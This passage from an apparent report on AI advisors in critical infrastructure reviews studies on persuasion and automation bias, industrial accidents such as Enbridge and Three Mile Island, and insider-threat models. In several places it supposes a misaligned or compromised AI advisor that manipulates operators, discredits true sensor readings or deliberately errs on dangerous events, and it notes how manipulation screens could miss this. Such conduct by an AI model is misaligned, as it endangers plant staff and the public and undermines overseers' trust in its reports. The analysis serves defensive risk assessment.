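| Subject | Changed sides (told to manipulate) | Changed sides (given a goal only) | Committed money (told to manipulate) | Committed money (given a goal only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 2.10 | 1.83 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
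| Finance | 3.44 | 3.05 | 1.52 | 1.38 |
| Health | 1.42 | 0.79 | 1.16 | 1.02 |

The effect was large in finance, where 65% of the people whose first choice of investment the manipulative model opposed changed sides, compared with 35% of those who read opposing cards. In health, only the 1.42 in the table differs reliably from 1. The other health figures could be due to chance, as could the effects on money in public policy.

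Some of the variation between topics may come from the study's design. The health cards were unusually persuasive, which made the model look weaker by comparison. Participants also found the model repetitive and less knowledgeable on health, perhaps because of its safeguards on medical topics. Nobody has run the same test on maintenance advice. The finance task seems closest, since both involve technical details that are hard to check mentally, but an experienced engineer knows much more about pumps than most of these participants knew about investment funds.

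Participants in India also gave significantly different results from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the UK and US samples were mostly similar. In health and public policy, Indian participants were more likely to commit to an action even though their beliefs strengthened less often. A study that measures only whether people believe an advisor may therefore give a poor estimate of what they will do.

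More frequent manipulation did not reliably lead to more influence. In the public policy studies, the model used a manipulative technique in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to manipulate and in 8.8% when given only a goal. Yet Akbulut and colleagues found no significant difference between the two conditions in how often people changed their views or acted on them. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change, but they may not have caused it, because the model could have resorted to them with people who were already resisting.

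Casting doubt on other sources of information was one of the techniques associated with more change. In the study, these sources included other people, institutions and the news media, but the assistant in the pump example does something comparable when it calls the sensor faulty. Its sentence contains no threat, flattery or false urgency, so a plant that screened for bad advice by checking for manipulative language would probably let it through.

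These studies measured one-sided persuasion on questions where people could reasonably disagree, so they don't show how often people accept factual errors. They do suggest that a model with a goal of its own can pursue it effectively without special rhetorical instructions.

### Clinicians resisted wrong advice, and much of the right advice too

Professionals making decisions in their own field are a better guide to how operators would behave. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 35 clinicians from six US health systems, most of them surgeons and emergency doctors. In each of 12 timed, simulated cases, they decided whether an injured child needed a blood transfusion and whether the child needed neurosurgery. For half of the decisions, a simulated AI summarised the child's condition and then recommended an answer after the spoken report on the child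 ended. A quarter of those recommendations were wrong.

The clinicians were more often right with the summary and recommendations than with no AI support, and their accuracy did not differ significantly between cases with right and wrong recommendations. In 31 of the 102 decisions with a wrong recommendation, the clinician moved on before it appeared. In the remaining 71, clinicians switched from a right answer to a wrong one twice and gave a wrong first answer six times, so the advice may have caused errors in eight decisions, or 11% of the 71. In another 26 decisions, the clinician was wrong before the advice appeared, and the advice may have discouraged some of them from thinking again.

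The clinicians mostly resisted the advice, whether it was good or bad. When they had already chosen a wrong answer and then saw a right recommendation, they changed their answer in 15 of 66 decisions. They were still somewhat selective, since they gave up a right answer for wrong advice in only 2 of 31. Twelve of the 35 said that they had ignored the recommendations altogether. The numbers are small, and each clinician made several of the decisions.

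A much larger study found the opposite. *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) describes a way to test how AI affects its users. The participants were 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses, according to their university's account of the research, *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (Ohio State University, 2025). Each participant assessed ten patients from vital signs, laboratory results and other data, and rated from 0 to 10 how concerned they were that the patient would need emergency care. Depending on the case, they saw an AI's estimate of the risk, its notes on the relevant data, both or neither.

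Accurate predictions improved performance by 50% to 60%. When the AI was most wrong, performance fell by more than 100%. Good performance meant high concern for emergency patients and low concern for the others, so a fall of that size presumably means people worried more about the others than about the emergency patients. The AI's notes on the data did not prevent this, even when they did not support its prediction. Rayo said the prediction, displayed as a solid red bar, "swept everything else away".

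Experience is one likely reason for the difference between the two studies, since nearly all the Ohio State participants were students. But professional training is not enough by itself. Mastrianni and colleagues cite research in which radiologists struggled to tell right AI predictions from wrong ones and made poor decisions when the predictions were wrong.

Timing is another likely reason. The trauma clinicians heard the case first and had usually made up their minds before the recommendation arrived, whereas the nursing students saw the prediction while they were still forming a view. Mastrianni and colleagues describe two earlier experiments with people who weren't experts in the task, and both support this explanation. In one, participants saw the AI's prediction at the start, and those with less time were less likely to adjust far enough away from it when it was wrong. In the other,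 participants made their own decision first, and those with less time were less likely to switch to the AI's. Time pressure seems to favour whichever opinion came first. An operator in a hurry may be fairly safe if they read the panel before the assistant's diagnosis, but may not be if they read the diagnosis first.

### Why people follow an aid that they know is imperfect

The best-known experiments on automation bias used simulated flying and process control, long before language models. In Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA, 80 students each flew eight simulated flights on a desktop computer. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button when they passed points on a map, and pressed other buttons when any of four gauges entered a red zone. Half of them had a monitoring aid that announced these events and gave instructions. They knew that the aid could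 be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction at six others. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (omission errors), while students without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (commission errors), and 23% followed all six. Each could have avoided the commission errors by looking at another part of the same screen.

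Nonetheless, the aid was useful. Students with it responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, and students without it to 83.7. On the 88 events where the aid worked, it added about 11 correct responses, and on the 12 where it failed, it cost about 6. Put as rates, it gained 0.127 correct responses for each event it handled properly and lost 0.516 for each one it got wrong. If $f$ is the share of events on which the aid fails, and an error on one of those events costs $k$ times as much as an ordinary error, the aid does more good than harm when

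$$0.127\,(1-f) > 0.516\,k f$$

If all events matter equally ($k=1$), the aid is worth having as long as it fails on fewer than about 20% of them. If it fails on events that matter ten times as much, the limit drops to about 2.4%. An advisor could therefore improve a plant's average performance and still leave the plant worse off, if its errors coincide with the dangerous events. A misaligned or compromised advisor could deliberately err on those events. The calculation assumes that people check the aid equally often however rarely it fails, which favors the aid.

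On average, students underestimated the aid's reliability, guessing about 82% when the true figure was 94%. Those who thought it failed more often made fewer errors, but errors were most closely associated with a feeling that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges and the map. Students who reported this feeling made more errors of both kinds, especially commission errors.

Skitka considered two explanations for the commission errors. People might look at the gauges and give them too little weight, or they might never look. To separate the two, Skitka gave people both sources side by side. In one version, 61 students imagined they were shift supervisors at a nuclear power plant. A computer and a set of gauges disagreed about whether the reactor was overheating. The students knew how reliable each source was and had to decide whether to shut the reactor down.

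The bias towards the computer disappeared, with an average of 0.04 on a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer). This supports the second explanation, that people follow a wrong aid mainly because they don't check it. The students did lean towards whichever source recommended a shutdown, especially when a mistake might release radioactivity. In that setting, they would have been less likely to follow a computer that wrongly indicated normal operation than one that wrongly raised an alarm.

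This reassuring result is harder to apply to language models. Skitka's students had fixed figures for how reliable the computer and the gauges were, but a language model can also generate reasons to distrust the gauges. Comparing the two sources helps operators less when they accept those reasons. The engineer in the pump example had a true reading available but accepted the assistant's explanation of why it didn't count.

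Wrong advice also seems to do more damage than missing advice. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) gave people a diagnostic aid for a simulated process-control task. The aid worked perfectly for several trials and then, without warning, gave either a wrong diagnosis or none. Both failures made performance worse, but the wrong diagnosis reduced accuracy much more. When the aid gives no diagnosis, people at least know they have to find the fault themselves. Skitka found the same pattern, with averages of 3.92 errors out of six for wrong instructions and 2.44 for missing ones.

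Skitka found that crews of two made no fewer such errors than people working alone.

### Trained crews and false information

Very little of this evidence comes from people who run plants, but what there is gives some grounds for optimism. In a 2019 pilot at Sandia National Laboratories in the US, a two-person crew faced falsified indicators, and procedures and automatic systems kept the plant safe. This is encouraging about plants as a whole, but it is weaker evidence that people recognize false information, because a plant can stay safe while its crew is mistaken about what is happening. The pilot also involved only one crew.

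False indicators are in one way a harder test for operators than false advice, because they corrupt the evidence an operator would use to check the advice. They are an easier test in another way, because a gauge can't explain a wrong number or answer the operator's doubts, as an AI advisor can.

Procedures protect operators by prescribing checks and responses that don't depend on anyone's theory of the fault. They offer the least protection when events go beyond what they cover. Andersen and colleagues studied five licensed crews in such situations. This sample is also small, but an AI advisor would probably have the most influence in these conditions, because the crew has to work out a response and would welcome a plausible explanation.

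No published trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to have given licensed operators wrong advice from a language model. How often they would follow it is therefore unknown, and any estimate is extrapolated from other people doing other tasks.

### Which results apply to operators?

A licensed control-room operator should follow wrong advice less often than the students did, because the operator has a large panel of instruments, procedures that specify which ones to read, and years of practice on the equipment. Skitka's reactor scenario suggests that people weigh a machine's advice sensibly when they can see the other evidence, and control rooms are designed to show it. The trauma clinicians are probably the closest match among the participants, because they were trained and used to working under pressure. For a familiar event, their 11% is a more plausible starting point than the 65% of wrong instructions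 that Skitka's students followed.

But the clinicians had a clear account of the case before the advice arrived. During a complicated fault, hundreds of alarms may sound at once, and a tool that summarises them could provide the first coherent account the operator receives. A product marketed for faster alarm analysis gives its advice at this point. The Ohio State result is more relevant to this situation, as are the experiments in which people short of time stayed close to the AI's first prediction.

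The figures from Jones and colleagues fit maintenance engineers and planners better than control-room operators. Engineers and planners ask an assistant questions in ordinary language about things they are unsure of, often with no gauge in view and no quick way to learn whether the answer was right. They usually have more time to check than operators do, but they may not use it, since Skitka's students often didn't check even when a glance would have been enough.

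Replacing these extrapolations with measurements would not be hard. Nuclear operators already train in simulators, where instructors insert equipment faults to see how crews respond. An instructor could also insert a wrong recommendation from an assistant and record how many crews act on it, how long they take to notice the error, and which instrument reveals it. Morey and colleagues' approach, as Ohio State University describes it, would also require testing crews with the assistant when it performs well and when it is mediocre, because a crew that rejects everything would pass a test made up only of bad advice.

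## What do past incidents show about operators who were misled?

Experienced operators have sometimes acted for hours on a false belief about their plant's condition while the instruments in front of them contradicted it. In the best-documented cases, the belief came from a colleague's explanation or a misleading display, and nobody meant to deceive them. People who deliberately deceive infrastructure staff have mostly wanted passwords or money. Publicly known cases of tricking someone into operating equipment are rare, and none appears to involve an AI advisor.

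### Seventeen hours at Enbridge

On the evening of 25 July 2010, an underground oil pipeline called Line 6B burst in a wetland near Marshall, Michigan. Its owner, Enbridge, controlled it from Edmonton, Canada, where staff took more than 17 hours to discover the rupture and restarted the pumps twice in the meantime. The fullest account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012).

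Enbridge's leak-detection software calculated the pipeline's expected flow, compared it with the meter readings and raised an alarm if oil seemed to be missing. Operators relied on a specialist analyst to interpret these alarms. The analyst was not responsible for running the pipeline, and operators had the final authority to stop the flow, so the analyst's position was close to that of an AI advisor.

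The analysts often attributed alarms to column separation, a bubble of vapour that forms where the pressure in a pipe is too low. The software assumes that the pipe is full of liquid, so a bubble makes it unreliable. One analyst told investigators that column separation accounted for three of the five calls in a typical 12-hour shift. A large leak also leaves a void in the pipe, so the software can show column separation whether or not there is a leak.

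Enbridge's pipe burst in the last minute of a planned shutdown. Within five minutes the operator received several pressure alarms and the software's most severe leak alarm. The analyst on duty phoned at 6:05 p.m. and said column separation had caused the leak alarm. The alarm then cleared by itself, as these alarms do whenever the flow stops, and the operator and a colleague stopped worrying about the low pressure at the Marshall pumping station. The pressure there stayed at zero all night. The operator had already seen three signs of a leak, which was enough under Enbridge's procedures to alert field staff.

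Enbridge did not require a written record at shift changes, and nobody told the incoming operator about the alarms. That operator expected a difficult start because one pumping station was out of service for an inspection. The pumps started at 4:04 a.m., and eight minutes later the severe leak alarm came back. A second analyst also blamed column separation. By 4:24 the pressure beyond Marshall was still below 1 pound per square inch (psi). The procedures required staff to shut down the line if they could not restore the column within ten minutes, but a shift lead and the analyst told the operator to keep pumping. Another shift lead turned to an unapproved draft procedure that allowed more time.

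They stopped pumping after about an hour. Oil had been entering the line at about 396,000 gallons an hour, but the terminal at the far end had received only about 71,000 gallons since the start. During the attempt, the operator told a colleague at that terminal that the line either had drained during the shutdown or was leaking.

At 6:35 a.m. a shift lead called the on-call supervisor, and the analyst joined them. The analyst said the missing oil was filling the line instead of flowing through it. When the shift lead asked whether the leak alarm was valid, the analyst said it was false because the software was unreliable during column separation. The supervisor approved another try. The terminal operator had told both shift leads and the analyst that morning the line might be leaking, but the analyst dismissed the concern. The second start lasted about half an hour, and the pressure beyond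 Marshall never rose above 4 psi.

The two restarts pumped about 683,000 gallons of oil into the broken pipe, 81% of the total spill by the NTSB's estimate. Most of the spill therefore resulted from decisions that staff made ten hours or more after the rupture, when they had time to confer. Nobody died, but about 320 people reported symptoms consistent with exposure to crude oil, and the cleanup cost more than $767 million.

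### From an unreliable alarm to a false one

The analysts were right that column separation makes the software unreliable. Enbridge's flowchart required them to report that the software was showing column separation and was not reliable, and to leave the decision to start the line to the operator. The flowchart did not use the words "valid" and "false", which came from the control room. But the shift lead asked for one or the other, and the analyst chose "false". That implied there was no leak, when the unreliable software could not settle whether there was one. The assistant in the pump example makes the same mistake when it treats a known sensor fault as proof that the bearing is cool.

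Staff also had evidence that did not depend on the software, including the zero pressure and the missing oil. Column separation usually forms on high ground, and the land near Marshall is fairly flat. The company's records listed only three earlier alarms on Line 6B as column separation, none near Marshall. The operators on the first two shifts did not check the elevation or the alarm history before accepting column separation as the explanation. The NTSB concluded that staff gave more weight to the analyst's flawed interpretation than to reliable signs of a leak.

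The software had detected a real leak, and staff overruled it on a person's advice, which is nearly the opposite of automation bias. They had seen many leak alarms and few ruptures, so a harmless cause seemed plausible. A language model that explains alarms would be doing the analyst's job, and it could make the same mistake even if every sensor and alarm worked.

Even if column separation was by far the likelier cause, restarting was a bad bet. Suppose, with invented figures, that keeping the line shut while someone inspects it costs \$1 million and restarting a ruptured line costs \$500 million. If $p$ is the probability of a rupture, inspecting first is cheaper on average whenever

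$$500p > 1$$

which means whenever $p$ is above 0.2%. An analyst whose explanation was right 99 times in 100 would still be giving bad advice by recommending a restart without an inspection. Checking how often an advisor's diagnoses are right would miss this error, because the advisor's accuracy would look excellent.

The on-call supervisor was in charge but deferred to the analyst, whom the NTSB describes as the team's de facto leader. Enbridge regularly tested its operators, but neither the company nor the regulator required analysts, shift leads or supervisors to show that they were still proficient. The supervisor did not know enough to question the analyst effectively. The supervisor's approval was therefore a weak check, and a manager's approval of an AI's diagnosis would be similarly weak if the manager could not assess it.

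An operator on the next shift looked back through the data, found the large pressure drop at Marshall and told a shift lead. At 10:16 a.m. another shift lead asked a regional manager whether to send someone to walk along the pipe. The manager thought not, reasoning that nobody had phoned and that someone would have noticed the smell on such a fine day. The manager was also willing to let the control centre start the line a third time.

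People had been reporting the smell to the local emergency number since 9:25 the previous evening. Firefighters looked for a natural gas leak, found none and left, and nobody told Enbridge. At 11:17 a.m. a worker from a gas company phoned the control centre to report oil in a creek, and staff closed the valves on either side of the rupture within about a minute. An inspection at the site could have revealed the rupture much earlier.

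Enbridge had made the same mistake in 1991, when staff in its Edmonton control centre blamed alarms on column separation and instrument error and pumped oil into a broken pipeline for more than an hour. The accident spilled 1.7 million gallons and led to the ten-minute rule. By 2010, according to one operator, staff were used to exceeding the limit. Canada's National Energy Board also found that Enbridge had misinterpreted alarms and departed from approved procedures. The rule was a good defence against a persuasive explanation because it required staff to stop pumping whether or not they believed there was a leak, but it worked only when they followed it.

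### Deepwater Horizon, Three Mile Island and the 2003 blackout

Another wrong explanation came before the blowout on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in April 2010, which killed 11 people. The crew was running a negative pressure test to check whether cement at the bottom of an oil well had sealed it. In this test, the crew lowers the pressure in the well and watches whether it rises again, which would mean something is leaking in. The pressure rose three times, to 1,262, 773 and 1,400 psi.

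According to witnesses from BP, which was drilling the well, a supervisor on the drilling crew blamed a "bladder effect", in which heavy fluid above a rubber seal pushes down on it and passes the pressure into the well. The crew's employer, Transocean, disputes the BP accounts, and the crew members most involved did not survive. According to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling's *Chief Counsel’s Report*, every industry expert the investigators consulted agreed that no such effect exists. Even if the effect were real, releasing the pressure from the pipes would have removed it.

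The explanation met some resistance. A trainee asked about the effect and accepted the answer. One of BP's two site leaders kept discussing the 1,400 psi reading for so long that, by the leader's own account, the crew found it funny. The leader also insisted on a second test through another pipe, which showed no pressure and no flow. That would have been a good result by itself, but the first pipe still read 1,400 psi, and the readings should have matched because both pipes led to the same place. Something may have blocked the second pipe, perhaps thick fluid left over from preparing the test. The group accepted the second reading and never properly explained the first.

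This case is harder to reconcile with Skitka's experiments, which suggested that people follow a wrong aid mainly because they don't check it. The people on the rig did check, at length, and had the contradictory readings available. Experienced colleagues gave them an explanation for the reading that didn't fit and said they had seen it before.

Nobody on the rig appears to have asked the engineers on shore to help interpret the test. When an engineer called from Houston at about 9 p.m., one of the site leaders mentioned problems with the test but said they had been resolved. The well blew out later that evening. The other site leader was still defending the test results a week later, so people can keep believing a false explanation even after a disaster.

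An indicator light misled operators at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. On 28 March 1979 a relief valve opened as designed and then failed to close. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close the valve. Operators took it to mean the valve was shut, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours. Other indications contradicted the light, but more than 100 alarms sounded early in the accident, some important instruments were on the back of the control panel, and the printer that listed alarms ran more than 90 minutes behind.

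The operators were misled by their training as well as by the light. They had been taught to worry about overfilling the system, so they cut the flow of emergency cooling water from 1,000 gallons a minute to under 100. The commission concluded that if they had left the flow alone, the core would have escaped damage even with the valve stuck open. The leak stopped after a supervisor arriving for the next shift looked at the readings and had a backup valve closed. Operators at another plant had misread a similar fault in 1977, but neither the manufacturer nor the regulator had told power companies how to respond correctly.

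In the blackout of 14 August 2003, a lack of alarms misled operators at FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company. The company's alarm software had stopped working in the early afternoon without any warning that it had failed. The Register (2004) reports that the official investigation listed this failure among the direct causes of the blackout, which cut off 50 million people. The investigation's findings are in the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004).

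FirstEnergy's operators saw no alarms and thought the grid was in order. Staff at neighbouring grid organisations phoned to report problems, but their reports did not match what the operators could see. The operators took well over an hour to recognise that their own computers were failing, which left little time to prevent the collapse. The Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout* quotes the task force's conclusion that the company "did not recognize or understand the deteriorating condition of its system".

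NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) attributes the blackout to what people and organisations decided, did and failed to do, not to an alarm failure or a tree touching a power line. This is a fair objection to blaming misleading information alone, and it applies to the other accidents too. Enbridge had a rule that would have stopped the first restart after a few minutes, and the Deepwater Horizon crew had no written standard for passing the test. The same wrong explanation would probably have done much less damage in a better-run organisation.

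The two explanations from colleagues are the closest parallels to a language model, because someone could raise a doubt and get an answer. The valve light and the silent alarms are more relevant to older automation.

### Deception to gain access

Most social engineering against infrastructure companies aims to gain access to computer systems. The victim opens an attachment, gives away a password or approves a login, and the attacker carries out the rest of the attack. The victim does not need to know anything about valves or breakers, and may work in an office far from the control room.

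The standard example is the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid, in which attackers emailed infected documents to staff at electricity distribution companies. Months later, they used stolen login details to take control of operators' computers and open breakers at about 30 substations, cutting power to roughly 225,000 customers. US government investigators suspected but did not confirm that the attackers first got in through the emails. Later analysis by security specialists treated the emails as the route.

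The attackers switched off the power themselves rather than using the emails to persuade operators to do it. The operators knew something was wrong, and some watched the cursor move across their screens without being able to stop it. Crews travelled to the substations and restored supply by hand within hours.

The attackers in Ukraine also tried to keep customers from reporting outages by flooding at least one company's phone lines. At Enbridge, a manager had treated a lack of calls as evidence that there was no leak, although nobody had deliberately prevented people from calling. A plant that relies on outside reports to expose a false account should know whether those reports can get through.

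Fraudsters have also used imitation voices and faces. In 2019 the head of a British energy company sent €220,000 to a fraudster after a phone call that seemed to come from the chief executive of its German parent. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call with fake versions of colleagues. In 2025 the FBI warned of AI-generated voice messages that imitated senior US officials, partly to get into people's accounts.

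The frauds against Arup, which designs infrastructure, and the British energy company both sought money. No public investigation from 2024 to 2026 appears to describe a cloned voice persuading utility staff to operate equipment. Such an attempt is technically plausible, since an imitation that convinces staff to authorise a payment might also convince them to follow an operating instruction. Control-room operators may be harder to fool than finance staff, though, because they can look at the process and usually know who has authority to give the order.

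The FBI's most recent warning is also about access. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that attackers have run AI-enabled campaigns against several critical infrastructure sectors since at least October. The warning came on 5 December 2026, the same week CISA said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes the tools as AI agents that automate attacks.

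ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) adds that the FBI's warning centres on ARTEX, an open-source program for testing a network's security, which attackers began to abuse within weeks of its release in July. Such tools automate the work from scouting a network to stealing its data, but people still choose the targets and supervise. The FBI named no victims and gave no count of incidents. None of these accounts involves an AI misleading an operator about equipment. They relate to AI advisors only indirectly, because an intruder who gets into a company's network may be able to compromise its AI assistant.

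### Deception about the equipment itself

Stuxnet is the best-known case of malware that hid physical damage from operators. Researchers discovered it in 2010 and concluded that it targeted Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, where it interfered with the centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that separate uranium isotopes. According to Ralph Langner, an engineer who analysed the code, one version recorded 21 seconds of normal readings and replayed them in a loop during the attack, so the staff saw a healthy process while the equipment was under strain.

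The replayed readings were meant to keep the operators from acting. This is simpler than getting them to open a valve, because an operator who sees normal readings has no decision to make and needs nobody's permission. Approval procedures offer little protection here, as in the pump example.

Despite the false readings, the staff at Natanz presumably knew that centrifuges were failing, because Iran removed unusually large numbers of them around the end of 2009. But the centrifuge model in use was unreliable anyway, so ordinary breakdowns would have been a natural explanation. It is not publicly known whether anyone there suspected sabotage. A security company in Belarus found the malware while investigating why a customer's computers kept restarting, a problem unrelated to the centrifuges.

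Hoax radio calls to pilots are a much closer example of tricking someone into operating equipment. In late 2016, an impostor gave instructions to aircraft over an aviation radio frequency near Melbourne, Australia. One Virgin Australia crew, who had full authority over their aircraft, broke off their landing and climbed in response, although the airport's control tower had given no such order. Police later charged a 19-year-old.

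Breaking off a landing is a standard safety manoeuvre, and pilots train to do it promptly when a controller tells them to. Obeying a false order uses some fuel and a few minutes, while ignoring a real one could cause a collision, so the crew was right to obey first and check afterwards. They would presumably have been more reluctant to follow a plainly dangerous order. In Skitka's reactor scenario, students likewise tended to favour whichever source recommended a shutdown. Advice that sounds cautious may get the least scrutiny, which is a problem in plants where stopping a machine can also cause harm.

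In August 2023, someone stopped trains in Poland by broadcasting the radio signal that orders an emergency stop. About 20 trains halted near the city of Szczecin on the first night, and further incidents followed over the next few days. The system did not check who had sent the signal, and trains that received it braked automatically. This differs from misleading an operator, because the drivers had nothing to decide until their trains had stopped.

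Polish officials said that the broadcasts also included the Russian anthem and part of a speech by Vladimir Putin, which made a genuine emergency seem unlikely. Traffic resumed within hours, and the railway reported no danger to passengers. Police arrested two Polish men. The case is good evidence about radio systems that accept orders from any sender, for which authentication is the obvious remedy, but it is weak evidence about whether people follow bad advice.

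Of these deliberate cases, only the Melbourne hoax shows an outsider persuading someone to operate equipment. Sabotage by a plant's own employees is different because they already have access and don't need to deceive an operator.

### How the false accounts ended

In most of the cases, someone had access to evidence against the false account well before it ended.

| Case | Source of the false account | Contrary evidence | Who challenged it | What ended it |
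|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enbridge, 2010 | Leak-detection analysts | Zero pressure, missing oil | Pipeline and terminal operators | Call from a gas company worker |
| Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | Drilling crew, according to BP witnesses | 1,400 psi in one pipe | A site leader, in part | The blowout |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Valve indicator light | Other plant readings | Supervisor from the next shift | Fresh look at the readings |
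| Blackout, 2003 | Silent alarm system | Calls from neighbouring grids | Staff of those grids | Operators noticed the computer failure, too late |
| Stuxnet, found 2010 | Malware replaying old readings | Failing centrifuges | Not public | Discovery of the malware |
| Ukraine, 2015 | Emails with infected attachments | Not public | Nobody, as far as is known | The attack itself |
| Melbourne, 2016 | Hoax caller | The tower's own instructions | Nobody before the aircraft climbed | Contact with the real tower |
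| Poland, 2023 | False radio signal | Anthem and speech in the broadcasts | Railway staff | Checks by staff |

At Enbridge and Three Mile Island, the people who got closest to the truth had not taken part in the original diagnosis. They came from another shift, site or company, and had no earlier judgement to defend. On the Deepwater Horizon, the engineers on shore were best placed to take a fresh look, but the one who called was told that the problem was over.

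Two Enbridge analysts on successive shifts gave the same wrong explanation, so a new shift does not guarantee a fresh look. An AI advisor could make such repeated errors more common. If every shift asks the same assistant about the same alarm, and the assistant can read the previous shift's notes, it may give the incoming crew the same diagnosis in better wording.

Doubt alone was not enough either. The night operator at Enbridge said the line might be leaking, but restarted it two hours later. The terminal operator was busy with other problems and let the matter drop. The site leader on the rig asked for another test but accepted its result. Each of them needed either conclusive evidence or a rule that required everyone to stop even without it.

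### Gaps in the public record

These cases don't show how often operators follow false accounts, because investigators write reports about disasters and almost nobody writes one when an operator rejects a bad explanation and shuts down a pipeline. Enbridge's analysts received an average of between 1.6 and 4.2 calls about alarms per 12-hour shift in 2010, or roughly 1,200 to 3,100 a year. The NTSB examined the few that concerned this rupture. The analysts may have been right about nearly all the others, or wrong about some without visible harm.

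Secrecy is a bigger problem in the deliberate cases. Iran has not published a full investigation of Stuxnet, so public accounts rely mainly on the code and on what international inspectors saw. They show what the malware did to the displays, but not what the operators thought. Companies also have reasons to keep quiet about an employee fooled by an impostor, particularly if the attempt failed. The accident reports are much better evidence, because investigators could interview staff and read transcripts of their calls, and because the companies had reasons to contest any mistakes in the reports.

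First reports of sabotage can also be wrong. In November 2011 an Illinois state intelligence centre reported that hackers in Russia had broken into a waterworks and burned out a pump. Federal investigators found no evidence of an intrusion. The suspicious login belonged to a contractor who had connected at the waterworks' request while travelling in Russia, months before the pump failed. A phone call to the contractor would have cleared this up. Investigators also considered sabotage after the 2003 blackout, and IT World Canada reports that their interim findings included no evidence of malicious insiders or outside saboteurs.

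Cases in which an outsider tricks someone into operating equipment are rare, for at least two possible reasons. Such deception may be difficult, because the deceiver needs to know the plant, the procedures and the right moment. Or attackers may seldom try it, because stolen access lets them operate the equipment themselves, as in Ukraine. A misaligned AI advisor with no connection to the controls would not have that option, and it might already know the plant better than an outside caller would. The rarity of human attempts is therefore only weak reassurance about AI.

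No public case appears to involve an AI advisor that misled operators into a physical incident, whether by mistake, through tampering or in pursuit of its own aim. Many of the language models in use have been in service for only a year or two, so there has been little time for such a case to happen and be investigated and published. A case could also be hard to recognise, because the assistant's answer may not have been recorded. At Enbridge, investigators could establish that an analyst had called the alarm "false" because they had a transcript of the conversation.

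## Does an AI advisor fit the models of insider threat?

An AI advisor partly fits the models of insider threat. Some models describe what an insider can do, and these fit fairly well, since staff trust the advisor, consult it repeatedly and may give it detailed knowledge of the site. Others describe how debts, grievances and trouble at work turn an employee against an employer, and an AI has none of these.

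### Access, authority and knowledge

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) advises governments on protecting nuclear sites from theft and sabotage. Its guide *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats* lists three attributes that give insiders an advantage over outsiders. Access lets them reach areas, equipment or computer systems. Authority lets them carry out operations or direct other people. Knowledge can range from slight familiarity with the plant to expert understanding of its safety systems. An insider doesn't need all three, and the guide gives the example of a headquarters manager who can rarely enter a facility but could issue a false delivery order.

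With these advantages, insiders can pick the most vulnerable target and the best moment. They can also spread an attack over a long period, in steps too small to notice.

An AI advisor can know a great deal, and it has access to whatever records the plant gives it. It has no authority of its own, so it must rely on that of staff. In the pump example, the control room operators would probably have ignored an anonymous note about a faulty sensor, but they listened to the maintenance engineer.

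The formal definitions leave AI out. The IAEA defines an insider as an individual with authorised access, and CISA's *Defining Insider Threats* covers any person who "has or had" authorised access to an organisation's resources or knowledge of them. This matters because many controls assume a person whom an employer can interview, dismiss or report to the police.

CISA divides insider threats by intent. Negligent insiders know the rules and ignore them, accidental ones make mistakes, and malicious ones mean to do harm. CISA also lists collusion with outsiders and threats from third parties such as contractors and vendors.

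### Maroochy and Doel

In early 2000 the sewage system of Maroochy Shire, in Queensland, Australia, developed unexplained faults. Pumps stopped when they should have been running, and alarms did not reach the central computer. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), the council suspected its new control system and called back Hunter Watertech, the contractor that had installed it. Reinstalling and checking the system did not help, and because it kept no log, the engineers could not see what was going wrong until they started recording its radio traffic in February.

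On 16 March they confirmed that a person was causing the faults, but did not know who. Ten days later a pumping station overflowed, releasing about 800,000 litres of raw sewage. On 23 April police stopped a car and found a laptop, a radio and one of Hunter Watertech's control computers.

The driver had been the contractor's site supervisor on the project until December 1999. He then asked the council for a job, and it turned him down in January. Abrams and Weiss call him the "ultimate insider" in *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study*, although he never worked for the council.

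A court sentenced him to two years in prison. Abrams and Weiss record that his appeal failed, but according to the case history at Queensland Judgments, the appeal court set aside six of his 30 convictions in May 2002 and left the sentence unchanged. He had argued that a malfunction or mistakes by council staff could have caused some of the suspicious messages. Expert witnesses said that staff trying to repair the damage had sent some of the other odd messages in the logs. Separating sabotage from ordinary problems was therefore difficult even with logs, a suspect and the equipment from the car.

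On 5 August 2014, someone drained the lubricating oil from the steam turbine at Doel 4, a Belgian nuclear reactor. The turbine overheated and was badly damaged, and the reactor shut down automatically. The damage was outside the nuclear part of the plant, but the reactor was out of service for more than four months. Investigators treated the incident as sabotage, probably by someone with access to the site, but they have not publicly identified a culprit.

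During the Maroochy attacks, the former supervisor had knowledge and stolen equipment but no authorised access or authority. Read strictly, the IAEA's definition excludes him, but CISA's includes him because of the words "or had". CISA's definition also suits AI better, because the procedures and maintenance schedules that an assistant helped to write stay in use after a plant cancels its contract for the assistant.

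At Doel, investigators who knew which people had access and knowledge could list the suspects and the things to protect without a theory of anyone's motive. A plant that buys an AI advisor can likewise work out what the advisor could affect long before anyone can say whether the model has aims of its own.

### How an employee becomes a saboteur

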